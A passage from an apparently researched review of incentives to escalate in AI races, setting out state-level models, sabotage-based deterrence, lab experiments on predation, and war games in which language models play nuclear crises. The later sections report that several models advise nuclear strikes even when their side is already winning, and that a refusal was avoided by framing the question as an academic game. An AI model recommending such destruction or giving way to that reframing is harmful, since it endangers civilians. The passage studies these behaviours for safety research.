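V is the value of the AI if it is safe, and π is the probability that it is. S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second, D is the cost of a disaster to each state, and I is the cost of deployment. The state that comes second can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. Since both states suffer the disaster, D cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other, and the advantage of going first is

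(1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, the AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, a disaster is worth −200, deployment is worth −10 and the winner takes everything. Going first is worth −30 and letting the rival go first is worth −80, so the advantage of going first is 50. A worse disaster would leave this advantage unchanged, as in the race between firms. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect peace, worth 0, so it has no reason to accept −30.

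As with firms, this holds only if the rival would deploy anyway. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the earlier choice of whether to race. They find that when the perceived risks exceed the first-mover advantage, the states may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan answers that his model describes a race already under way. Fear of a disaster may therefore do more to prevent a race than to stop one that has begun.

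The fear can even speed up a race if a state considers itself more careful than its rival. If the rival's AI had only a 50 percent chance of being safe in the example, letting the rival deploy first would be worth −100, and the advantage of deploying first would rise from 50 to 70. In this case, a worse disaster would give the state more reason to hurry.

Sharing the prize can remove the incentive to go first. Neither state would gain by doing so if the one that came second could count on about 42 percent of the prize's value. The effect of better monitoring depends on the stage of the race. Early on, a state that can see its rival is far from success can take its time. Near the end, a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

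The two states in the model are identical, so we can't use it to learn whether a dominant state would be more aggressive. Each hurries to take first place, which here is the same as avoiding second. Neither expects the other to drop out.

### Sabotage, and the threat of sabotage

A state can also slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The single-round version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Sabotage gives a state an edge over a cooperative rival and keeps a hostile one from getting ahead. Both therefore choose sabotage, even if neither expects the other to give up.

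Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma often makes cooperation easier, because players can punish a betrayal in a later round. In Root's model, however, repetition makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Fearon's 1995 article describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't help them, because a dead victim can't retaliate. The outlook in Root's model improves when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation, which is closer to the result of Abraham and colleagues than to Tan's.

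Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will disable the project, and because every state expects this, none will try. The rivals have a reason to act because the leading state may dominate them if it can control its AI, and the AI may threaten everyone if it can't. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out similar premises: a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research, and an AI that escaped American control would be no better for China than American dominance.

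In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But under the proposal, states could first use covert operations to spoil the training of a model, then open cyberattacks, and attack data centres only as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to racing, argues however that if AI projects become well protected against hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

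Another objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that waited for certainty might find that its rival's AI could already block the attack. Supporters of deterrence can answer that an AI project that began to improve itself rapidly would be a clearer signal, if rivals could detect it. And if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, there will be less reason to attack, because power will shift only a little at a time.

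Mazarr's most serious objection is that the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Deterrence by sabotage requires states to be ready to strike first, on ambiguous evidence, which could produce what he calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* compares mutual deterrence, which would slow both sides, with an open race, in which each side tries to speed itself up and slow its rival.

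Under Powell's condition, if an attack destroyed only 1 percent of the value at stake rather than 10, a shift in power of about one percentage point would be enough to justify it. Deniable sabotage that destroys little is easier to threaten than war, but for the same reason it is more tempting to carry out. The comparison is imperfect because a war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, while sabotage may only delay the rival.

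Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and become resilient enough that neither fears sudden defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over attempts to hold rivals back. Such reassurance works best on a state that would attack out of fear. It would do little to stop one that expected to gain from its rival's defeat, though strong defences could still make an attack pointless.

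### Who has more reason to escalate

| Model or proposal | Stronger motive | Main reason to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Powell, preventive war | The state about to lose its military advantage | Fear of the terms it will have to accept later |
| Stafford and colleagues | A capable follower with a hostile rival | Fear of the rival's victory |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Neither, since the states are identical | Taking first place and avoiding second |
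| Root, single round | Both | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The follower in AI | Fear that the leader will dominate or lose control |

In the models that distinguish between leader and follower in AI, the follower usually has more reason to escalate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly contrasts a frontrunner that can pause from a position of strength with a laggard tempted to cut corners. But a dominant state has the stronger motive to escalate when it leads in military power and expects to lose that lead, for example because a weaker state has overtaken it in AI.

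In most of these models, a state attacks or takes risks because it fears what its rival will do after succeeding, and defeating the rival would prevent that. If B could bind itself to the 65–35 split in Powell's example, A would accept and leave B in place. A state might still prefer to attack only if it gained from the rival's absence itself, perhaps because it could stop paying for its defences.

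## Experiments with people

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give one player lower costs or more money, set what each player earns from every outcome, and see whether the stronger one attacks. In most of the experiments below that test this, the stronger player fought no harder than theory predicts, and sometimes less hard. The main exception is a game in which fighting one rival could scare off the next.

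Most of the participants were students or online workers playing for small sums. Wellford (1993), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, surveyed laboratory markets in *Antitrust*. She reports that executives, traders and officials generally behave much as students do in these markets, and that higher stakes usually make behaviour less variable without changing the average.

### The search for predatory pricing

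Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith were the first to try to produce predatory pricing in a laboratory, as they described in *In Search of Predatory Pricing* (1985). Their market had a large firm and a small one. The large firm had lower costs and twice the starting capital, and it could push the small firm out without running short of cash. Wellford gives the large firm's earnings in each case.

| Situation | Large firm's earnings per period |
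|---|---|
| It has the market to itself | $3.42 |
| Both firms charge the price it prefers | $1.99 |
| Both firms compete hard | $1.10 to $1.80 |
| It charges predatory prices | $0.88 at most |

The large firm therefore gained $1.43 a period if the small firm left, while predation cost it at least $1.11 a period compared with sharing the market. To recover the cost of ten periods of predation, it needed the small firm to stay out of the market for at least eight periods.

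No large firm tried predatory pricing in Isaac and Smith's initial experiment. The large firms generally set a price that let both firms profit, and the small firms followed. Isaac and Smith then added a cost of entry, told the firms each other's costs and tried to make the players more competitive, but still found no predation. Finally, they had an accomplice play the large firm and always charge predatory prices. The small firm left, which showed that the large firm could have forced an exit all along.

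This counts against the idea that the gain from a rival's exit is enough to make a dominant firm attack, though the players may not have noticed their opportunity. In another market that Wellford describes, either of two low-cost sellers could have raised its earnings from $1.75 to $2.40 a period by holding back two units. But together they held back more than one of their ten units in only 8 of 146 periods.

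How players get their advantage may matter too. Wellford cites bargaining experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which people used an advantage more fully when they had first won it in a simple game than when they received it at random. The managers of a dominant firm probably believe they earned its position, so they may be more willing to use it than Isaac and Smith's players were.

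Isaac and Smith also tested rules against predation. These limited how much the large firm could expand its output after the small firm entered, and made it keep any price cut for at least five periods. Since there was no predation to prevent, the rules only raised prices and made the market less efficient.

In 1988, Glenn Harrison reported predation in a single session with several markets and experienced players. A firm that left one market could earn money in another, which should make it easier to drive out. Others have struggled to repeat the result. *Predatory Pricing: Rare Like a Unicorn?* (Gomez, Goeree and Holt, 2008) reports that predation did not appear in three replications. A simpler design was more successful at producing it. Firms first decided whether to enter, then chose their prices after learning who was in the market, so incumbents knew when they could earn monopoly profits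 and when they had a rival to punish. Some earlier experiments may therefore have failed to produce predation because participants were confused about when to fight, rather than reluctant to do so.

### Fighting one rival to deter the next

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. Each monopolist played eight periods against a series of different entrants. A "strong" monopolist always did better by fighting an entrant, while a "weak" one could profit from a fight only if the fight deterred later entrants. Even the weak type is dominant, since it already holds the market when the entrant arrives.

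Many weak monopolists fought every entrant in the early periods, even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists. By Selten's reasoning, a weak monopolist should share every time in that case. The players may have suspected that some of the others would fight however much they lost, as in David Kreps and Robert Wilson's reputation model, but Jung and colleagues found that several of that model's more detailed predictions failed.

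The hope of keeping rivals away does seem to have produced aggression here, and instructions to win are an unlikely explanation. Wellford explains that the players saw only a table of payoffs and neutral labels for their choices, so they could hardly have guessed that the game represented a market. She adds that this makes it unclear how the results apply to real markets. The monopolist could only make entry look costly to later rivals, and had no way to force out those that had already entered.

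### When driving out a rival requires no sacrifice

In the 1990s, American Airlines cut its fares at Dallas Fort Worth airport when other airlines began to compete there, and raised them again after those airlines left. The US government sued it for predatory pricing but lost, because the fares had stayed above American's costs. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment around cases like this, in which everyone knows that the incumbent has lower costs.

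In Hamburg, 228 students played seven rounds of four periods each, with newly drawn pairs and roles in every round. The incumbent's unit cost was 20 and its rival's was 30. Customers bought 80 − p units, all from the firm with the lower price, p. A firm paid 250 for each period it took part and received 50 for each period it stayed out. A rival that left could not return.

An incumbent with no rival did best by charging 50, which earned it 30 × 30 − 250 = 650 a period. If both firms charged 50 and split the customers, it would earn 200. Cutting its price to 30 and taking all the customers would earn it 250 immediately. It therefore had a reason to undercut its rival even if the rival could never leave the market, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

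In theory, the rival should foresee this and stay out. But without any special rules, 96 percent of rivals entered in the first round. Across all rounds, incumbents lowered their average price from 49.6 to 34.9 after entry, and 75 percent of their prices were too low for the rival to break even. Rivals lost an average of 235 a period while competing, and 61 percent of those that had entered by the third period later left. The incumbents then raised their average price to 50.7. By the final round, only 42 percent of rivals entered.

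The stronger player could force an exit and profit from it, but it priced less aggressively than the equilibrium prediction. The predicted price after entry was 30, and only 26 percent of incumbents' prices were below that. About half were between 30 and the rival's break-even price of about 37. The rivals made the clearer mistake by repeatedly entering a market where they were likely to lose money. Prices during these fights fell as the players gained experience, so unfamiliarity with the game may explain some of the early restraint.

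Other groups played under one of three rules for the dominant firm.

| Rule | Incumbents' prices that shut out the rival | Rivals entering at the first opportunity | Average price before entry | Average price after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 52% | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| No pricing below its own cost when a rival enters | 69% | 45% | 49.1 | About 50 |
| No price increase after a rival leaves | 66% | 61% | 50.0 | 39 |
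| No cut of more than 20 percent when a rival enters | 50% | 73% | 46.2 | About 50 |

The ban on later price increases tests the payoff explanation because it removes part of the reward for driving a rival out. An incumbent that drove its rival out at a price of 35 would then earn 425 a period instead of 650. Under the ban, the share of prices that shut out the rival fell only from 75 to 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. It should have fallen much more if the later reward were the main reason for fighting. Prices during the fights were higher under the ban, but the difference was statistically significant only when Edlin and colleagues compared them with the first two groups combined. Most of the aggression therefore seems to have come from the immediate profit of undercutting.

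The limit on price cuts had a larger effect because it directly prevented many of them. Where it did not prevent them, 88 percent of incumbents' prices still shut out the rival. Incumbents also learned to charge less before anyone entered, so that the limit would still let them fight a rival on price.

Consumers were better off under the last two rules. In the final three rounds, their benefit averaged 697 a period with the limit on cuts and 664 with the ban on increases, compared with 565 in the first two groups. But the limit on cuts reduced total welfare, because it attracted high-cost rivals that had to pay the fixed costs of taking part.

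### Waiting for the other side to leave

Price wars are also contests of endurance. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) tested Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's model of market exit with nearly 200 participants at two American universities. Two players, acting as firms, began each round in a market where each took in 100 points a second. If one left, the other took in 400 a second. Each player also had a running cost, drawn at random and known only to that player. A player with a cost of 250, for example, lost 150 points a second while both stayed and made 150 once alone. Each second, the round had a 1 percent chance of ending.

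In the second half of the sessions, the higher-cost player left first in 76 percent of contests and the lower-cost player in 18 percent. The rest ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. The median difference between the actual and predicted leaving times was zero. It made no clear difference whether staying meant losing money or passing up money players could have earned elsewhere.

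A rival's exit added 300 points a second to every player's income, whatever that player's costs, so this gain can't explain why the stronger players lasted longer. They had less to lose by waiting, and the market was worth more to them once they had it to themselves.

Oprea and colleagues also varied the chance of meeting a rival that would never need to leave, because its costs were below the 100 points it earned in a shared market. In some sessions fewer than 2 percent of players had such low costs, and in others about 14 percent did. Contests ended sooner in the sessions with more low-cost players, as the model predicts.

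In a similar experiment, people fought less than theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 participants in Mannheim compete for prizes of 100 points. In the main comparison, each player privately learned their own cost of staying in, between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second. Players with higher costs again gave up sooner. But when players competed with a clock running, they held out for about 18 percent less time than predicted. When they had to decide in advance how long to stay, the shortfall was about 8 percent and could be due to chance.

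The players gave up just as early when they faced a new opponent every round, so they weren't cooperating to save money. They also didn't move closer to the prediction with practice. Dislike of risk could explain the result, because a cautious player should leave such a contest earlier.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp point out that most experiments on related contests find the opposite, with people spending more than predicted. This happened in seven of the ten studies they list in which spending raises the chance of winning, and in four of the five in which the highest spender wins for certain. In those contests, each side usually chooses how much to spend in advance and pays all of it, win or lose. Seeing losses mount may make people give up sooner, rather than draw them further in as the story of the dollar auction suggests.

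In both experiments on endurance, players knew their own costs but not their opponent's, so the stronger player did not know it was stronger. But Oprea and colleagues cite a three-player experiment by Marc Bilodeau, Jason Childs and Stuart Mestelman in which everyone knew which player should give in, and that player did so only 41 percent of the time. A dominant actor may therefore end up in a long fight because a weaker rival refuses to leave when it should.

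### Unequal power and first strikes

Unequal power can also make it harder to reach a deal. In *Balance of Power and the Propensity of Conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) let two players bargain over a prize and fight for it if they failed to agree. When the players could only accept or reject a preset division, the balance of power did not affect how often they fought. When they made their own demands, unequal players fought more often than equal ones.

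The agreements reflected the stronger player's advantage, but each player was unsure what the other would demand. Equal players can more easily settle on half each. This uncertainty might help explain why a strong side and a weak side fight even when both would prefer a deal. But this isn't evidence that the strong side is more aggressive, because a fight can also start when the weaker player asks for too much.

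Fear can cause an attack even when neither side gains from the other's defeat. *Preemptive Strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes an experiment with pairs of players in which either one or both had a button. Pressing it cost the attacker a little money, cost the other player much more, and stopped that player from attacking. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money. Players were more likely to attack when both had a button than when only one did, which suggests that many attacks were defensive.

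A player with the only button had complete power over the other player and nothing to fear. That player's relative restraint fits the idea that reassurance can prevent an attack. But attacking could only lose the player money, so the experiment doesn't show how such a player would behave if they could profit from eliminating their rival.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5.

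Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie gave each company 50.

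A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, and one company's setback did not harm the other.

The table shows a company's expected earnings from a nine-round race.

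| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | The company chooses Unsafe once, its rival never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, constant Unsafe play hurt both companies badly. But one Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival that always played Safe, and the leader could stay ahead by matching its rival's moves. The game rewarded finishing in front, and neither company could drop out or force the other out, even when the follower had no realistic hope of catching up.

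Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's choices between gambles in an earlier task to predict how often they played Unsafe. Instead, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choices between gambles did not significantly predict how often they did so. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups.

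Some of the Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent may have been a reasonable attempt to win, although choosing Unsafe more than half the time looks reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a simpler game with only four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At the highest risk, the only equilibrium in this simpler game is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe. But the full game allows other strategies, and a player facing such a copier could choose Safe for four rounds and then Unsafe until the end. This would earn about 64 points on average, compared with 59 from staying Safe.

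The researchers then ran analyses they had not planned in advance, looking for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The strongest pattern was that people responded to their opponent. In a model without interactions between the different influences, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

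The effect of being ahead depended on what happened in the previous round. The next table gives the estimated change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player was ahead, calculated from the researchers' fullest model.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| The player chose Safe, the opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the opponent Safe | +19% |
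| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were ahead were therefore more cautious if they had just chosen Safe, but not if they had just chosen Unsafe. In an estimate that ignores the previous round's moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The explanation in the paper's title, falling behind, fits only part of this pattern.

Winners had also played Unsafe more often than losers, which is likely under the rules because Unsafe development is faster. This doesn't show that leading made people reckless. Some players may have been ahead because they kept choosing Unsafe, while others may have thought they needed another Unsafe move to protect their lead. The data can't separate these explanations.

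These estimates are also uncertain. The 26 percent drop is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the model leaves out each player's first move. The difference between leaders who had just played Safe and those who had just played Unsafe is clearer. But neither result reaches the usual 5 percent threshold in another model, planned in advance to study attitudes to risk, and the effect of the opponent's last move also narrowly misses it. Even the fullest model leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

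*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is. Players who had just chosen Safe fit that prediction, but those who had just chosen Unsafe did not. The instructions may also have encouraged risk-taking by telling players they were competing for supremacy. No group played the same game with neutral wording, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from the payoffs rather than from being told to race.

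## Experiments with AI agents in crises and races

Researchers can run the same contest between AI agents hundreds of times, changing one rule or one sentence of the instructions at a time. They were doing this before language models could play such games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents to gather fruit in a simple video game where they could fire a beam to knock a rival out of play for a while. The agents learned to fire more often when fruit was scarce. An agent gains much more by removing its rival then than when there is already more fruit than it can collect. The result fits the payoff explanation, although neither agent was stronger than the other.

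The behavior of language-model agents is harder to interpret, because they follow written instructions and have tendencies from their training. In the experiments below, the stronger side may have the larger arsenal, the lead in a contest, or the sole power to destroy the other. The same side doesn't always have all three advantages.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state, Alpha, had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while the other, Beta, had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

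On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions on an "escalation ladder", an idea Payne took from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a number that the models didn't see.

| Actions | Hidden number | Examples |
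|---|---|---|
| Eight concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a small pullback |
| Return to the start line | 0 | All forces go back to their original positions |
| Eleven non-nuclear moves | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Four nuclear signals and threats | 125 to 350 | Moving tactical weapons forward, a test explosion |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 | A tactical strike on a military target |
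| Four steps of a nuclear campaign | 575 to 950 | Strikes on homeland bases, threats to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher number gained territory, and the wider the gap, the more it gained. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. A lead of 5 points ended the game, and otherwise the side with more territory at the end won. Nine games could run to 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns that both models knew about. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent risk of accidentally going one to three rungs higher, and the opponent could not know that this was unintended.

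No model chose any of the eight concessions in the tournament, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, which made up about 7 percent of all choices.

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and that at least one side went as far as tactical nuclear use in 95 percent. Each figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. The second figure counts every action numbered 450 or more as nuclear use, including two threats against cities, so it may overstate how often a model fired a weapon.

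Nuclear moves seldom made the opponent back off. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Those actions include signals and threats, but *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary for King's College London, applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use alone. For actions numbered 450 or more, the full paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another.

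### Whether the rules rewarded making the other side yield

The scoring makes the refusal to concede less surprising. If one side made a symbolic concession (−5) while the other launched a full-scale assault (80), the conceding side lost territory in proportion to the gap of 85 and got nothing in return. The two sides also couldn't share, because one side's gain was the other's loss and every game had a winner. In the terms of Hold or Yield, a player could get W or L but never S.

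The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". So the tournament gives little reason to think the models were more aggressive than their goals required.

The differences between models are more informative because all of them played by the same rules. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities and finished within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear signal in 40 turns. Payoffs alone can't explain that difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had found similar differences between older models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs. Google's models exploited cooperative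 opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when doing so greatly lowered their scores.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. The samples are small, and Payne points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models were also told that their state or regime might not survive.

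Even then, GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. It reached that level, 1,000, twice, when accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once.

Whether the stronger state escalated more depends on what counts as strength. Alpha, which had the larger arsenal, suffered 34 of the 46 accidents, and Payne attributes this to Alpha making more nuclear-level moves. But Alpha was also assigned the role of aggressor in every game and had the smaller army. It may have turned to nuclear weapons because its role was to press for advantage, or because it couldn't win on the ground.

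Some of the most dramatic moves came from the weaker side, measured by territory. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In Claude's game against itself, the side 3.95 points behind on turn 5 had won by turn 7. These cases resemble the desperate follower in the model of Stafford and colleagues more than a dominant actor finishing off a weak rival.

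Role-play may also have contributed. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable and his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its own erratic moves. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its style in either role. The roles therefore probably don't explain the differences between the models, but they could still have made all three more warlike.

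### Striking first when the sides are equal

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) had agents choose in each period either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. It didn't use the biographies or the ladder. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking alone the best and being attacked while doing nothing the worst. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games of every version, for a total of 320 games.

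| Version | Games ending in war | Wars in which only one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 48% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 22% |
| Two agents, exactly ten periods | 100% | 35% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 79% |

All the games had a limit of ten periods, but only the agents in the third version were told this. War broke out in every game of that version, which is the equilibrium outcome if players reason backward from the last period, as in Selten's chain-store game. Several agents spelled out this reasoning before attacking, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but did so in every game when it was told the length.

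People often act less aggressively than equilibrium predicts, as the incumbents did in Edlin and colleagues' pricing experiment. The language models in this version followed the equilibrium prediction more closely, which may be because their training data included the textbook theory.

Comparing games with and without messages helps separate fear from greed. In the basic version, both agents attacked at once in 27 games and one attacked alone in 25. With messages, mutual attacks fell to 7, but one-sided attacks stayed about the same, at 27. Reassurance therefore seems to have prevented wars in which each side was trying to strike first. It did not reduce attacks on a peaceful opponent, although an agent that attacks alone may also be acting out of fear. GPT-5 gave both motives together, noting that attacking brought the best outcome against a peaceful opponent and avoided the worst against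 a hostile one.

The two agents were equally strong. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, so the experiment couldn't vary the size of the gain from exit. The instructions also didn't specify whether the benefits of peace added up from one period to the next. An agent that assumed they did had much more reason to keep the peace than one that thought the game offered a single prize.

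### When only one side can destroy the other

In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy Beta without risk of retaliation. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, then had nine language models each act as Alpha's adviser and choose its move in the tenth and last round. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected the adviser "to WIN", meaning to end with more of the resource than Beta, and didn't mention civilians or morality.

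Alpha was always stronger in weapons, but Touchent varied how much of the resource each side controlled. Alpha had 10 percent to Beta's 55 in one scenario, both had 30 percent in another, and Alpha had 55 percent to Beta's 10 in the last. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which each model advised a launch, with results for English instructions before the slash and Japanese after it.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
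|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 79 / 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 93 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 97 |
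| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

Of these experiments, this one came closest to varying the gain from removing a rival. Destroying Beta turned certain defeat into victory when Alpha was losing, but gained nothing by the stated goal when Alpha was winning, because Alpha could have kept its lead by matching Beta's strongest conventional move. If the models were responding to the gain from removing Beta, they should have launched most often when losing and least often when winning. Averaged over the nine models in English, the launch rate was 88 percent when Alpha was losing, 77 percent when it was tied and 64 percent when it was winning.

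Most of that decline came from Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large and Qwen3-Max launched in every English run, even when Alpha had already won. The reason given in GPT-5.2's outputs was that a launch removed the remaining uncertainty, while Claude Sonnet's output once gave the reason that a launch would capture the rest of the resource. Since the rules did not penalize a launch, even a tiny imagined benefit was enough to justify one. By that reasoning, a dominant actor may destroy a beaten rival just because nothing discourages it.

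Besides Alpha's position, the scenarios also differed in their history of moves and public statements. In the one where Alpha was winning, it had just announced that it intended to "conclude this decisively". Every model received the instruction to win, so the results can't show how many launches that instruction caused. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

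### Changing the words but not the rewards

The Claude models were far more restrained when the instructions were in Japanese, although the game and payoffs were the same. When Alpha was tied or winning, the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and 5 times in 180 Japanese ones. Touchent then tested whether the language of the instructions or of the reasoning mattered more, using Claude Sonnet in the scenario where Alpha was winning.

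| Language of the instructions | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect, but the instruction to write out the reasoning also had a strong effect. With English instructions and no such request, Sonnet launched 40 percent of the time, about as often as when it was told to reason in Japanese. When told to write out all its analysis in English, it launched more than twice as often.

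Sonnet often brought up moral considerations that the instructions had left out. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases in which it used moral language and 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. It produced its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint. Using a language other than English didn't always make launches less common. Gemini Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs when Alpha was winning but in every French and Portuguese run.

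In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) looked for simple ways to make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of a war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which one model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Rivera and colleagues had found escalation in all five models they tested. Elbaum and Panter used a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times from a neutral starting point.

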